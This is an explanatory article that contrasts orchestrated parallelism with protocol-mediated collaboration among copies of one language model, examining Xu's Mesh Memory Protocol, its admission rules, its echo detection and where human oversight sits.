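# Orchestrated parallelism and protocol-mediated collective intelligence among instances of one language model

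## The distinction and where it comes from

Orchestrated parallelism and protocol-mediated collective intelligence are two ways for several copies of one large language model to work on the same task. (A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue whatever text it receives.) In orchestrated parallelism, one party passes work between the copies and decides what to do with each result. In protocol-mediated collective intelligence, the copies exchange structured messages under shared rules, and each copy decides which messages to store in its memory. Both names come from Hongwei Xu's April 2026 paper *Mesh Memory Protocol*, which describes a set of rules for such messages.

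Suppose a hospital manager uses three copies of the same model, each in its own window, to produce a report on waiting times. The first copy writes a draft, the second checks the figures against the records, and the third edits the text for outside readers. Information passes between the copies only when the manager pastes it from one window to another. The second copy finds an average wait of 47 days where the draft has 41, because the draft leaves out patients who transferred from other hospitals. The manager pastes this comment into the first window, and the first copy replies that transferred patients did part of their waiting elsewhere. The manager decides to use 47 and pastes the corrected page into the third window.

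Now suppose the manager gives three copies the same jobs, connects them and goes home. The second copy sends its objection directly to the first, which replies with its reason. The third copy, which has the hospital's reporting rules, sends both of them the clause under which transferred patients count. The first copy changes the figure, the second confirms it, and the manager comes back in the morning to a finished report. That report may match the other one word for word, but this time the copies settled the dispute over the figure by exchanging messages instead of relying on the manager's judgement.

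### Copies of one model

An *instance* is one running copy of a model. All instances of a model have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds to a given text. A *session* is one continuing conversation or task that an instance runs, with its own context and settings. Each of the manager's windows holds one session. The *context window* is the limited amount of text the model can take into account at one time, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. It usually begins with a *system prompt*, a standing instruction, written before the work starts, that often assigns a *role* such as checker or editor. An *orchestrator* decides which instance gets which work and what happens to the results. In the first case above, the manager is the orchestrator, but a program or another instance could also do this.

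Instances with identical weights can behave differently because an answer also depends on everything in the context window. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells a model that Google has a new chief executive. The model will use the name for the rest of that session, but its weights do not change, so the next user who asks will not get the new name. Roles and instructions also affect the answer, and even minor variations in a prompt can produce entirely different outputs (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026, *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*). One session may also have tools that another lacks, such as access to the hospital's records, or stored notes from earlier work that software puts back into its context window.

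Two sessions can diverge even when they start from exactly the same text. The model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The model then uses the text so far, including that token, to compute the probabilities for the next one, so a single different draw near the beginning can lead to a different argument and conclusion.

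The copies do share their training, including its mistakes. If the model has learned something false about how hospitals count waiting times, all three sessions probably share the error, so their agreement on the point is weak evidence. Bădică and colleagues write that groups running on one model are simpler to build, but that the model's abilities may limit what the whole group can do.

### Xu's formulation

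Xu states the distinction in one sentence, while describing three sessions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 working in Xu's company. Orchestrated parallelism is "one human routing work across three windows", while protocol-mediated collective intelligence is "autonomous mesh agents converging through structured CMB exchange across sessions". An agent here is a model with the tools and memory to pursue a task over many steps, and a mesh is a network whose members connect directly to each other. A CMB, or Cognitive Memory Block, is the protocol's standard message, with seven fixed fields.

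The sentence is part of Xu's larger argument that collaboration across sessions differs from parallel execution, in which agents merely work at the same time. Xu is concerned with work that lasts days or weeks, longer than any one context window can cover, with sessions stopping and restarting along the way. For such work, Xu says, an agent needs to be able to accept one part of a colleague's message while refusing another. It also needs to recognise an echo, which is its own claim returning through others and looking like independent support. After a restart, it needs a memory that already holds only what it judged worth keeping. Xu maintains that a protocol has to supply these abilities because a more capable model would not.

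Xu is the founder and sole operator of SYM.BOT Ltd, which develops the protocol. The company also funded the paper, and the three sessions are part of its daily operations. These ties don't make the distinction wrong, but they are a reason to be careful with its vocabulary, because "collective intelligence", unlike "parallelism", assumes that the arrangement achieves a result.

Two months later, Xu (2026) restated the aim more strongly in *Mesh Inference*: a population of agents should derive a conclusion that none of them holds alone, without a central coordinator. In April the contrast was with a human who carries work between windows, but by June it was with any such coordinator, including the software in commercial products that collects and merges the agents' outputs. The new aim also requires more than convergence. Three sessions that all end up at 47 days have converged even if one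 of them had the right figure from the start, but in that case they have not derived a conclusion that no member held.

### Protocols, present and past

Sander and colleagues define a protocol as a formal set of rules that governs how programs or agents communicate. It specifies the format, order and meaning of the messages, and often what happens when one is lost. The web works because browsers and servers from different makers follow the same protocol. Several protocols now exist for agents, and two matter most here.

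The Model Context Protocol standardises how an application built on a language model reaches outside tools and data. Anthropic released it as open source in November 2024 (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*). The revision of 28 July 2026 removed the protocol's sessions, which were lasting connections between an application and a tool server, not sessions in the sense used above (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request is now independent, but a server that needs continuity can issue a label, which the model passes back with its next call.

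Agent2Agent, which Google published in April 2025, standardises how one agent delegates work to another. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) lists the four objects the protocol defines: a task, a message, an artifact (the task's output), and a card that describes an agent. The protocol treats the other agent as opaque, so the delegating agent can see its card and the task's progress but not its memory, model, tools or plan.

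Xu considers both protocols well designed for their purposes but sees a gap in what happens after a message is delivered. Neither protocol specifies how a receiver should agree with one part of a message and dispute another, or how it should trace a returning claim to its origin. In the June paper, Xu writes that such protocols "define the envelope, not the cognition".

Others had reached the same diagnosis. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a travel agent program that sends a correctly formed message to a booking agent. The booking agent can extract the task, but the protocol gives it no reliable way to establish what the words refer to, so its model has to guess. In the Linux Foundation's press release on Agent2Agent's first year, *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026), a Cisco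 engineer called the protocol a "syntactic layer" and looked forward to richer semantics. The release itself credits Agent2Agent with a common semantic model, so the label is open to dispute. The gap seems real, but an argument about missing features cannot settle whether filling it makes a group of sessions perform better.

The ambition is older than language models. Around 1990 the American defence research agency DARPA began a programme on sharing knowledge between computer systems, and one result was KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language. Each KQML message opens with a word for the act it performs, such as asking or telling. *The current landscape of Agent Communication Languages* (Labrou, Finin and Peng, 1999) gives an example in which an agent named joe asks a stock server for the price of IBM shares, and the server tells joe that it is 14. Both messages name an ontology,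 an agreed set of terms and definitions, so that "price" means the same to each side. FIPA-ACL, from the standards body Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, has the same basic design and defines its message types through the beliefs and intentions of the agents.

Such definitions could have odd results. Under one formal account of KQML that Labrou and colleagues describe, an agent could "tell" another something only if it knew that the other wanted to know, so volunteering information would have required a new type of message.

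Neither language spread far. Xu argues that industry had little need for agents that exchange meaning, and that agreeing on formal ontologies took more work than the rigid receiving programs could justify. In Xu's account, language models remove the need for that work because they read ordinary prose. Other histories largely agree with Xu about ontologies. According to *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025), the burden of managing them, together with wordy message formats, confined FIPA-ACL to academic and defence projects. In *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025) put more weight on the limits of the agents, which could do too little to justify the effort of a common standard.

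A third explanation poses more of a problem for Xu. *CBCL* (2026), a proposal for a new agent language, cites Munindar Singh's criticism that the old languages relied on mental states nobody could verify instead of commitments that others can observe. A receiver that reads English does not solve this problem. Three of the seven fields in Xu's messages are intent, motivation and mood, and a receiving session can rely only on the sender's report of them.

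### Three questions in one distinction

Xu's two terms differ in who directs the work, how the sessions communicate, and whether the group achieves more than its members would alone. These differences need not occur together.

Bădică and colleagues sort groups of agents by whether control is central, decentralised or mixed. The central controller may be a language model that splits up the task and hands out the parts. Such a system has an orchestrator even though no human carries anything between windows, so Xu's April wording, with its one human and three windows, leaves out this common case. A group of peers (instances with no orchestrator to decide for them what to accept) also starts with some outside direction. In the classic definition that Bădică and colleagues repeat, an autonomous agent acts without direct intervention and controls its own actions and internal state. The hospital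 sessions come close to meeting this definition overnight, but the manager chose the job, wrote the prompts and supplied the files.

How structured the communication is varies independently of whether an orchestrator directs the work. An orchestrator can delegate through a highly structured protocol such as Agent2Agent, while sessions can write to each other directly with very little structure. Xu describes the agent teams in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code as sessions that share a task list and send one another free-text messages through a mailbox.

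A group can outperform its members without exchanging any messages. Sander and colleagues point out that asking a small model the same question many times and taking the most common answer can beat a single call to a leading model. Communication can also do harm. Xu cites earlier research on debates between models in which the agents reinforced each other's positions until they agreed, and in the June paper Xu leaves open when consulting the group improves an answer and when it produces a confident error. An observer can tell from a system's design and logs whether it has peers and structured messages, but establishing collective intelligence requires comparing results.

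The answers affect how much credit the instances deserve for the report. If the manager chose the figure of 47, the manager deserves part of the credit, and scoring the report as the work of three instances overrates them. If the sessions settled on the figure themselves, their credit still depends on whether one session with all the files would have found it alone.

Responsibility shifts in a similar way. A person who relays every message has had the chance to read them all, and can fairly be held responsible for what was passed on. Someone who was away is still responsible for the set-up (the roles, the files, the decision to leave the sessions unattended), but needs a record to learn which session introduced an error and which ones accepted it. Xu's protocol keeps such a record, though Xu concedes that messages are not yet individually signed, so identifying the author of a forwarded message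 depends on trusting the connection.

The two arrangements also differ in when a person can intervene. A human orchestrator can stop the work at every hand-over, because it waits there. Peer sessions carry on without waiting for a person, so anyone who wants the power to interrupt them has to reserve it beforehand. At Xu's company, the founder stands outside the mesh and keeps a veto on matters of principle, leaving ordinary decisions to the sessions. A hospital manager who wanted to approve every change to a published figure would need a stricter rule, and each such rule makes the arrangement more like orchestration.

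## How the Mesh Memory Protocol lets instances exchange and judge messages

Under the Mesh Memory Protocol, no session can write into another session's memory. A session broadcasts its message to every session connected to it. Each receiver compares the message with what it has already stored, decides whether to admit it and, if so, stores its own version. *Mesh Memory Protocol (MMP) Specification* (Xu, 2026) sets out these steps in version 0.2.3, dated 17 April 2026, which is the version the April paper describes. SYM.BOT's software page now points to a version 1.0, so some details may have changed.

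In the overnight dispute at the hospital, for example, the checking session has found that the average wait is 47 days, not 41, and needs to send this correction to the other sessions.

### Seven fields

The sender has to divide what it wants to convey among seven fields, which are the same for every agent and every subject. Its own language model does this, because the protocol's software never interprets running text. With the definitions from SYM.BOT's *Cognitive Memory Blocks (CAT7)*, the checker's message might read as follows:

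| Field | What it holds | The checker's text |
|---|---|---|
| focus | what the message is mainly about | average wait in the waiting-times report |
| issue | a risk, gap or open question | draft has 41 days, records give 47 |
| intent | the change the sender wants | correct the figure before publication |
| motivation | why it matters | draft leaves out transferred patients |
| commitment | who will do what, or what is already settled | checker will recalculate the other tables |
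| perspective | whose viewpoint, in what situation | figures checker, working from the records |
| mood | emotion and energy | concerned |

A sender with nothing to put in a field enters "neutral" instead of leaving it out, because the receiver's calculation needs all seven fields. The mood field can also include two numbers from −1 to 1 that rate how pleasant and how energetic the emotion is.

Each text comes with a vector, a list of numbers that an encoder (a small model trained to compare texts) computes from the text. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. In the messages Xu published, each vector has 32 numbers. A message also carries its sender's name, the time, an identifying key, and a list of the earlier messages it derives from. Nobody may change a message after sending it, so a correction must be a new message.

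Xu uses fixed fields instead of the ontologies that burdened KQML and FIPA-ACL. Agents don't need to agree on terms in advance, because a legal agent and a music agent can both fill in "focus". It is less clear whether these are the right seven fields. Xu calls them nearly independent of one another, and cites as confirmation that a trained network gave "mood" the most weight. But a high weight for one field doesn't show that the seven are independent, and "issue" and "motivation" overlap a good deal in the checker's message.

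A message's seven fields are short texts that cannot hold a recalculated table, and Xu's publications are inconsistent about where such material goes. The April paper defines a message as the seven fields plus an optional body, whose layout the agents may agree on during a task. The admission test ignores this body. But according to the caption of a captured message in the same paper (Listing 2), the specification has no body block, and all detail goes in the fields, where a receiver can evaluate it. The published specification matches the caption. Under it, the sender keeps long documents on its own disk and gives the file's location in the commitment field.

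Under the specification, receivers should ignore any part of a message they don't recognise, so a receiver built to it could lose a message's body without either side noticing. A receiver that does read bodies has a different weakness, because it admits the whole body based on seven short summaries.

### From drift to a decision

For each field the receiver computes an *anchor*, a weighted average of that field's vectors in the messages it has stored. Recent entries count more, as do entries that it trusts and entries that resemble the new message. The receiver then measures how far the new message lies from the anchor:

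drift = 1 − cosine similarity (anchor, incoming vector)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A drift of 0 therefore means that the field matches what the receiver has stored, and a drift of 1 means that the two have nothing in common. Each receiver also has a weight for every field, which reflects the receiver's role. The total drift is the weighted average of the fields' drifts.

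The receiver classifies each message in one of four ways. If all seven drifts are below 0.10, the message is *redundant* and the receiver discards it. Otherwise, the message is *aligned* if the total drift is at most 0.25, *guarded* if it is at most 0.50, and *rejected* if it is higher. Aligned and guarded messages both enter memory, but guarded ones have less influence. The redundancy test comes first because a message that repeats what the receiver already knows also has a low total drift and would otherwise count as aligned.

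Suppose that two sessions receive the checker's message. One watches over compliance with the reporting rules and gives focus and commitment a weight of 3 and everything else a weight of 1. The other reviews the quality of the report and gives the weight of 3 to motivation and perspective. With invented drifts, the same for both sessions, the calculation runs as follows:

| Field | Drift | Compliance session | Reviewing session |
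|---|---|---|---|
| focus | 0.10 | 3 × 0.10 = 0.30 | 1 × 0.10 = 0.10 |
| issue | 0.10 | 1 × 0.10 = 0.10 | 1 × 0.10 = 0.10 |
| intent | 0.30 | 1 × 0.30 = 0.30 | 1 × 0.30 = 0.30 |
| motivation | 0.60 | 1 × 0.60 = 0.60 | 3 × 0.60 = 1.80 |
| commitment | 0.10 | 3 × 0.10 = 0.30 | 1 × 0.10 = 0.10 |
| perspective | 0.80 | 1 × 0.80 = 0.80 | 3 × 0.80 = 2.40 |
| mood | 0.30 | 1 × 0.30 = 0.30 | 1 × 0.30 = 0.30 |
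| Sum | | 2.70 | 5.10 |
| Sum ÷ 11 | | 0.245 | 0.464 |
| Outcome | | aligned | guarded |

The reviewing session gets a higher total because it gives more weight to the two fields where the message is least familiar. It still admits the message, but if those weights were 5 instead of 3, the total would be 0.527 and the session would reject the message.

Real receivers would also have different anchors, since each builds them from its own memory, and this may matter more than the weights. SYM.BOT publishes weights, ranging from 0.3 to 2.0, for seven kinds of agent. A legal agent gives 2.0 to focus, issue and commitment, while a music agent gives 2.0 to mood. All seven sets of weights produce totals between 0.28 and 0.34 when applied to the drifts in the table, so all seven agents would treat the message as guarded.

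A message's age can also change the result. The specification includes an age term in the total, but the April paper leaves it out. If age counted for a tenth of the total (an assumed figure), a receiver with the general-purpose setting would compute 0.284 instead of 0.245 for a half-hour-old message, and the compliance session would move from aligned to guarded.

Each of the four outcomes applies to a whole message, although Xu presents the procedure as a way for a receiver to accept one part of a message and refuse another. The receiver treats the fields separately afterwards, when it combines each incoming vector with its stored ones. This changes the vectors it will compare later messages against, but a language model reads text, so what it learns from the message depends on the wording stored in memory.

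A more basic limitation is that drift measures resemblance, not truth. Such encoders mainly represent a text's topic, so a sentence that gives the wait as 47 days may lie very close to one that gives it as 41. If a receiver had already stored a similar message with the wrong figure, all seven drifts of the correction could fall below 0.10, and the receiver would discard it as redundant. Conversely, a false claim in familiar terms passes easily. The session's language model can reason only about messages that pass the test.

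The running software also seems to depart from the published rule. Xu (2026), in *Symbolic-Vector Attention Fusion for Collective Intelligence*, gives a slightly different formula, which compares the incoming vector with an average that includes the vector itself. Stored entries count in proportion to their similarity to the message. Taken literally, the formula compares a message unlike anything in the receiver's memory almost entirely with itself, so the receiver finds a drift close to 0 and discards the message as already known. Xu reports drifts above 0.30 for messages that genuinely differ, so either the stored entries resembled them somewhat or the software does something else.

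In the same paper's logs, receivers labelled messages "aligned" at total drifts of 0.002 and 0.005. With totals that low, a single field could hardly have reached 0.10, so the redundancy test should have discarded those messages. The logs may predate the test, which Xu added to the specification on 2 April 2026 because receivers kept accepting paraphrases of what they already had. This happened partly because an early encoder compared fragments of spelling and gave paraphrases a similarity of only 0.31. An encoder trained on meaning raised this to 0.69, while texts on different topics stayed near 0.03.

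People can also influence which messages are admitted, without relaying any themselves. When an authorised person acts on a message, the stored entry counts double in later anchors, and when they dismiss it, the entry counts half. They can also broadcast a directive that enters at double weight. In Xu's example, a founder tells the agents that a certain class of developer tools is of no interest, and Xu expects the agents to become less receptive to news about such tools. The arithmetic doesn't guarantee this, because storing a directive to disregard a subject also moves the receiver's anchor for focus closer to that subject, which lowers the drift of later messages about it.

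### The learned gate

The thresholds are the default in practice because they take less than a tenth of a millisecond. Xu also describes a small neural network, with about 604,000 parameters, that can make the decision instead. Its inputs are the seven vectors, the corresponding vectors from memory, the freshness of the message and the confidence in the sender. For each field it produces a *gate value* between 0 and 1. When the value is near 1, the stored vector stays close to the incoming one, and when it is near 0, a learned mixture of incoming and remembered material replaces the incoming vector. A final part of the network then classifies the message as aligned, guarded or rejected, but has no class for redundant messages.

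Xu trained and tested the network on about 237,000 examples, and it chose the right class for 78.7 per cent of the held-out examples. The examples come from 273 short stories, written by a language model, in which several agents comment on a user's day. In one, a coding agent notices mounting errors and a fitness agent notices that the user hasn't moved for two and a half hours. Xu paired each comment with every agent that had not sent it and labelled the pairs by rule. For example, a coding agent's comment about stress or lack of movement counts as useful to a fitness agent with a probability of 0.7. Useful comments got the label "aligned" if fresh and "guarded" if stale. Of the other comments, 70 per cent got the label "rejected" and the rest "guarded".

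The figure of 78.7 per cent therefore measures how well the network reproduces these rules on stories it has not seen. No person judged whether an agent should have admitted a given message, and Xu acknowledges that the result cannot replace such judgements. Since 67 per cent of the examples are guarded, a program that always answered "guarded" would already score about 67 per cent. Comparing messages as single vectors, the method Xu wants to improve on, scored 66.8 per cent, and weighted fields without a neural network scored 73.1 per cent, so separate fields did help on this test. But the network recognised only 57.8 per cent of the messages that the rules labelled "aligned".

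Xu says aligned and guarded messages are hard to tell apart because their fields differ only subtly in relevance. Under the labelling rules, however, the two differ mostly in age. Guarded pairs make up 67 per cent of the data. Rejected pairs make up 8 per cent and are 70 per cent of the useless pairs, so useless pairs make up about 11 per cent, and the 3 points that were not rejected were labelled guarded. The other 64 points of guarded pairs must be useful comments that had gone stale. Because the network receives freshness as an input, much of its task was to tell old messages from new ones, and success at that is weak evidence that it can judge content.

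Mood's high gate value calls for similar caution, because Xu built a preference for mood into the training. The training procedure penalised the network whenever mood's gate value for an accepted message failed to exceed the average of the others by at least 0.1. Mood's gate value averaged 0.497, against 0.295 for focus and 0.056 for perspective, a ranking that Xu describes as one the network discovered without being told. The gap that emerged, about 0.35, is larger than the penalty required, but Xu names training without the penalty as a comparison still to be made. Many of the stories also deal with stress and tiredness, where mood would matter anyway. The specification still relies on the finding, requiring even a receiver that rejects a message to pass any mood other than "neutral" to its application.

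### What enters memory

A receiver that admits a message is supposed to write a new one in the same seven fields, setting out what it has understood or done in light of its own work, and store that instead of the original. Xu calls this a *remix*. The compliance session might put "definition of waiting time" under focus, "the reporting rules count transferred patients" under issue and "47 is the figure to publish" under commitment. It also broadcasts the remix so that other sessions can judge it. If the protocol works as intended, each session's memory consists of its own conclusions, and a session that restarts with an empty context window can pick up from those.

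To prevent a flood of paraphrases, Xu allows a remix only if the receiver has made a new observation in its own field since its last remix, and the observation and the message together yield something that neither contained alone. Otherwise the receiver must stay silent and may not store the original message. In the hospital example, the session that edits the text for outside readers needs to remember that the figure is now 47, but it has no observations of its own to add. Under a strict reading, it would admit the correction and then retain nothing. Elsewhere the specification permits a minimal remix that records only what the receiver did, which would solve this problem but contradicts the stricter rule.

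Most memory systems for agents store incoming material more or less as it arrives and filter it only when a question comes up. In a 2023 experiment with simulated characters that Xu cites, the software kept every observation in chronological order and retrieved entries by similarity, recency and importance. Xu's protocol filters material before storing it, which in Xu's view makes whatever a session recalls relevant by construction.

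Filtering early keeps the memory small, and the session doesn't have to search through other sessions' raw messages after a restart. But the receiver has to judge relevance before it knows what it will need. A note that some patients had transferred from other hospitals might seem irrelevant to the drafting session on Monday but explain a discrepancy on Thursday. A system that filters on retrieval could still find the note, whereas a session that had rejected it would have to suspect that such a note existed and ask the sender for it again.

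The contrast is also less absolute than Xu's description suggests. The protocol still needs retrieval. A session searches its remixes by keyword, and a further selection by role, task and incoming message reduces them to about 500 tokens for the model to read. In comparing eight other memory systems, Xu also credits several with some filtering when memories are written. Voyager, for example, adds a skill to its library only after checking that it works. Xu claims novelty for combining role-specific admission, field by field, with a record of where each message came from.

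### Lineage and echoes

That record is the message's *lineage*. It lists the message's *parents*, which are the messages its author directly derived it from, and its *ancestors*, which are the parents, their parents and so on back to the beginning. The checker's original message has neither. The compliance session's remix has the checker's message as its parent. If the drafting session then remixes the compliance session's message, the new message has that message as its parent and both earlier messages as ancestors.

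Suppose that the drafting session's message, which also gives the figure as 47, now reaches the checker. To recognise this as an echo of its own claim, the checker compares the message's ancestors with the keys of all the messages it has produced itself:

ancestors(incoming message) ∩ own keys ≠ ∅

The symbols mean that the two sets have at least one member in common. Here they share the checker's original message, which shows that the claim goes back to the checker. The test is fast because each message carries its list of ancestors, so the checker doesn't have to trace the chain.

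The test detects descent, but a message that descends from a receiver's own may still say something new. The drafting session's reply that transferred patients did part of their waiting elsewhere also descends from the checker's objection, but it contains a new argument. Xu recommends that receivers silently drop any message with one of their own keys among its ancestors, and a checker that followed this advice would never see the reply. The recommendation also conflicts with another part of the same specification, which describes how an agent can put a question to the whole group and then collect every message that has the question as an ancestor. A receiver would do better to keep such messages but not count them as independent support.

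The test can also miss real echoes. If a session reads the checker's message and later states the figure as its own observation without naming a parent, the lineage is empty and the claim looks independent. Xu recognises this problem but addresses it only for moods, not for figures or arguments. Agents wait about a minute before broadcasting a mood that another agent's message may have caused. Echoes can also go undetected in very long exchanges, because Xu recommends keeping at most 50 ancestors and dropping the oldest first. The oldest is the original claim, which its author needs to see in the lineage to recognise the echo.

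No record of messages can reveal the errors that copies of one model share from their training, either. Two sessions can state the same error independently, and their lineages will correctly have no overlap.

### A captured message

Xu illustrates the protocol with a message captured on 20 April 2026 (Listing 1). A session in a marketing role on a Windows computer sent it to a session in a technical role on a Mac to check that messages arrive intact between the two systems. The six fields other than mood each have a drift above 0.84, and the total drift is 0.6131. Under the paper's thresholds, the receiver should have rejected any message with a total drift above 0.50, but the recorded decision is "aligned".

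This could happen because the neural network, which the entry lists as the method used, judges messages with a trained classifier that applies no thresholds. The network also estimates the total drift. That total cannot be an equally weighted average of the seven field drifts, because six of them are above 0.84, which would make the average at least 0.72 even if mood had no drift. The message therefore broke no rule that applied to it, but a reader of the April paper could not know that, because the paper gives only the threshold rule in full.

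Xu's explanation in the caption is harder to accept. Xu writes that the network admitted the unfamiliar content through low gate values, between 0.0003 and 0.0009 for six fields and 0.1785 for mood. In Xu's paper on the network, however, low values replace the incoming field with a mixture that draws on memory, and Xu describes a field with a gate value of 0.06 as suppressed. Training also pushed gate values down for messages that the network should reject. The captured entry therefore records an acceptance but has the gate values of a rejection. This may be because its fields contain strings of hyphenated technical terms, which have little in common with stories about tired programmers. In any case, the example shows that the software can process and store a message, but not that the receiver selected the useful fields and held back the others.

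The entry's lineage is also faulty, since it lists the entry as its own parent and ancestor. Xu attributes this to an error in how the software computed keys, and reports that a later version corrects it. Even with that correction, the Mac session appears to have stored the sender's text unchanged instead of writing a remix. According to the specification, a key is a hash of the field texts, a short code that changes whenever the texts do. The entry has the same key as the message it came from, so if the software computed the key that way, the two also have the same wording. The entry also names the Windows session as its creator and gives that session's marketing role under perspective. The April paper also mentions that the Claude Code plugin preserves the full incoming message in the receiver's memory, which the rule about remixes forbids.

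The corrected software computes a remix's key from its fields, the parent's key and the receiver's name, so even a word-for-word copy now gets its own key. This also repairs the echo test. Before the fix, while the Mac session had the Windows session's message stored under the original key, it could have wrongly treated a third session's reply to that message as an echo of its own earlier message.

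## Criteria for telling the two arrangements apart

The surest way to find out which arrangement a group of sessions has is to change one thing about the group and observe the effect. Five properties matter: who routes the work, who decides what a session accepts, whether the content of messages makes a difference, where memory resides, and who sets the goals, roles and vetoes. These are separate from how well the group performs. Whether a group runs Xu's software doesn't settle the question, because a group can run it and still wait for a person at every step, and other sessions have worked without such software for two weeks while nobody carried messages between them.

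### Five tests

The test for routing is to take the person away and see whether the work continues. With the hospital manager's three windows, it stops at the next hand-over. It would also stop without a manager who pasted every reply into every window unread and so decided nothing. A second test can separate these cases by replacing the person with a short script that copies every reply into every window. If the reports stay much the same over several runs, the person only carried text, and if they change, the person was selecting what to pass on. Several runs are needed because random draws make single runs differ anyway. Xu's phrase about one human routing work across windows covers both cases. The essay *The Ensemble Age* describes engineers who select, since they decide when to take a problem that one company's model cannot solve to another company's model.

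To test acceptance, an observer can send the same message to two sessions with different memories and compare the outcomes. Different outcomes are not enough, because a central program may have a rule that sends corrections to the compliance session and not to the editor. The observer should therefore swap the two memories and send the message again. If the outcomes swap too, they depend on what the sessions have stored, but if they stay with the session names, they come from a routing rule. The observer also has to define acceptance in advance, since any language model can read an instruction and then disregard it. A message may enter a session's memory without affecting its work, or affect the work and leave nothing in memory.

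Instances can also exchange messages freely without influencing one another. An evaluator can test whether the content matters by replacing messages with blanks, with messages of similar length from another job, or with copies in which one figure has been changed. If a blank works as well as the checker's correction, the correction served at most as a signal to start the next step. Changing a single figure is the most demanding version of the test, because a receiver may react to a message's topic and ignore what the message says about it.

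An evaluator can find where a session's memory is held by restarting it with an empty context window and checking what earlier information it can still use. The evaluator then repeats the test without the session's own files, and again without the files it shares with others. A session has its own memory if it can recover the information from its own files, but depends on the group if it can recover it only from a shared folder or a briefing by another instance.

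Someone also chose the goal and the roles, and that person may never handle a message. One can test their influence by changing the goal midway or vetoing a step, and measuring how much of the group's conduct changes and how soon. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that people nominally "in the loop" of interacting models have delayed, indirect and partial authority. Their claim is conceptual and comes without measurements. The delay, at least, is easy to measure, and it matters because a veto does little once the hospital has published its report.

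Some vetoes exist only on paper. In Claude Code's agent teams, one session leads the others. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a teammate in planning mode must send its plan to the lead for approval. The software then approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it. A description of the team's structure would give the lead a veto over plans, whereas an observer who submitted a bad plan would discover that it has none. (The teammate's later edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks.)

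These properties can vary separately. Even if each test had only two possible answers, there would be 32 combinations, and Xu names two. Those two overlap, since in both a person normally sets the goal and the content of messages is supposed to matter. Most working systems match neither combination.

### Could one clever orchestrator do the same?

Xu raises an objection to the whole distinction: a single orchestrator with a shared memory, which routes messages according to each session's field weights, could produce the same behaviour without a protocol. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

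1. Whether a session admits a message depends on the message, the session's stored memory and its role weights.
2. An orchestrator with a shared memory can hold the stored messages and weights of every session.
3. It can therefore make the same calculation for each session and pass on only what that session would have admitted.
4. Sessions that receive the same text in the same context behave the same way, apart from random draws.

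If all four premises hold, nobody could tell the two systems apart by their output. The published threshold rule satisfies the first, since drift depends only on the message, the weights and what the receiver has stored, adjusted for age and trust, which an orchestrator could also record. The third is ordinary arithmetic, and the fourth follows from how copies of one model work. The second holds for three sessions in one company but may not hold for a hospital and an insurer, because neither would give its records to a shared orchestrator.

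One of Xu's three replies is that a mesh has no central arbiter of acceptance, because each receiver judges messages against its own anchors. Xu cites an episode in which one session stopped a change of method that another had already accepted. Xu argues that it doesn't matter whether the refusal came from the drift calculation or from the model's reasoning about a document, because either way "the receiver decided, not a central dispatcher".

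This reply concerns where the decision happens, but the result is the same if the orchestrator has the same information and makes no mistakes. Because Xu treats the mechanism as irrelevant, Xu also admits many systems that have an orchestrator. A helper session that reads the reporting rules and refuses a bad instruction from its leader also decides as a receiver. Behaviour differs only when the receiver has information the orchestrator lacks. For example, a checker that has just opened a patient record and not shared it can reject a claim that a central program would have let through. The protocol's drift calculation could not catch the conflict either, because it uses only stored messages. The session's language model would have to notice it, and could do so under an orchestrator as well.

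Another reply is that, under the protocol, a session restarts from remixes it wrote itself, not from what a routing table selects from a common store. Xu infers that a misconfigured orchestrator cannot erase the sessions' roles. The two arrangements do behave differently, at least when something breaks. A fault in the central table could give every session the wrong memory at its next restart, while a fault in one peer's weights begins with that peer. The advantage shrinks if one person configured all the peers from the same template, since they may then share a fault that has to be repaired in each one. A central system could also have every session write its own summaries and store them separately, which would remove most of the difference in normal operation.

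The remaining reply is that lineage crosses agents, so sessions can detect echoes and auditors can trace claims without a central log. Again, this mostly changes where the record is kept, and the orchestrator may even do better. It delivered every message, so it has a record of what each session received and could flag a figure as possibly second-hand even when the session repeating it names no parent. The protocol's echo test misses that case. Distributed lineage has the advantage when the log is lost or when the participants trust nobody to keep it.

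Xu concludes that an orchestrator can route but cannot receive on behalf of an agent whose admission depends on its own anchors. That is correct if the anchors are private, but the objection assumed they are shared. Xu adds that the distinction becomes structural once the work outgrows any single attention window. That limit affects an orchestrator that is itself a language model, but not a program with a database, which has no context window. Xu also concedes that for a bounded task with three sessions, one session's attention and a shared message channel would be enough, and leaves open at what size or duration the protocol becomes necessary.

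The objection therefore holds when the orchestrator sees everything and works correctly. An experimenter could expose a difference only by switching the orchestrator off, corrupting its routing table or withholding information from it. Even without such failures, it matters for privacy and accountability where decisions are made, but this is no reason to expect a better report.

### Hard cases

The two weeks of unattended work mentioned above produced a C compiler, which translates C code into machine instructions. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how sixteen instances of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it for Anthropic in early 2026. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. The resulting 100,000 lines of code can build Linux 6.9 for three families of processors, though one of them needs another compiler for an early stage of start-up.

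No session led the others, and they had no way to message each other. Each worked on its own copy of the code and claimed a task by placing a small text file in a shared folder. If two sessions claimed the same task, the version-control system git forced the later one to choose another. A session that finished its task merged the others' changes into its copy, uploaded the result and deleted its task file. A loop then started a new session in a fresh container. Its only record of the previous session was the shared files, which included progress notes and, often, lists of failed approaches.

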